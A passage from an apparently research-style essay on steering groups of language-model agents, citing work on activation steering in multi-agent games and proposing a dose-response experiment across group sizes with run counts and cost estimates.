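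Huh and Mohapatra come closer to steering a group in *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*. They learned directions for activation steering from records of agents playing games together, instead of from one agent's choices, and report better social and strategic performance across several open models. This suggests the method can be useful when agents interact, but it doesn't show whether increasing λ gradually would change a group's behaviour gradually.

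### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would use agents with memory and tools on a task whose results a program can check. Researchers would first test the members separately and publish a forecast for the group. They would then vary one intervention in ten small steps. The intervention could be the strength of a steering direction or the number of agents told to insist on checking sources. They would run each step 50 times at each group size (5, 50 and 500 agents), both for groups of copies of one model and for groups that mix different models.

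With 50 runs, the margin of error on the share of good runs is at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a sharp jump from a smooth rise. If the share rises from 10 to 90 percent over the ten steps, a smooth response would add about 9 points per step, while a sharp jump would put most of the 80 points between two neighbouring steps. Recording how each run ended would show whether single runs also changed gradually or always finished at one extreme. If the share jumped in groups of 500 but rose smoothly in groups of 5, that would favour adjusting the odds of a good run in small groups and keeping large groups away from tipping points.

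This design needs 3,000 runs and more than half a million agents in total. Qian's betting and position experiments together cost $138.76, but those agents only answered short questions. Agents that work for hours would cost far more, so a first version would probably have to use a cheap model and leave out the groups of 500.
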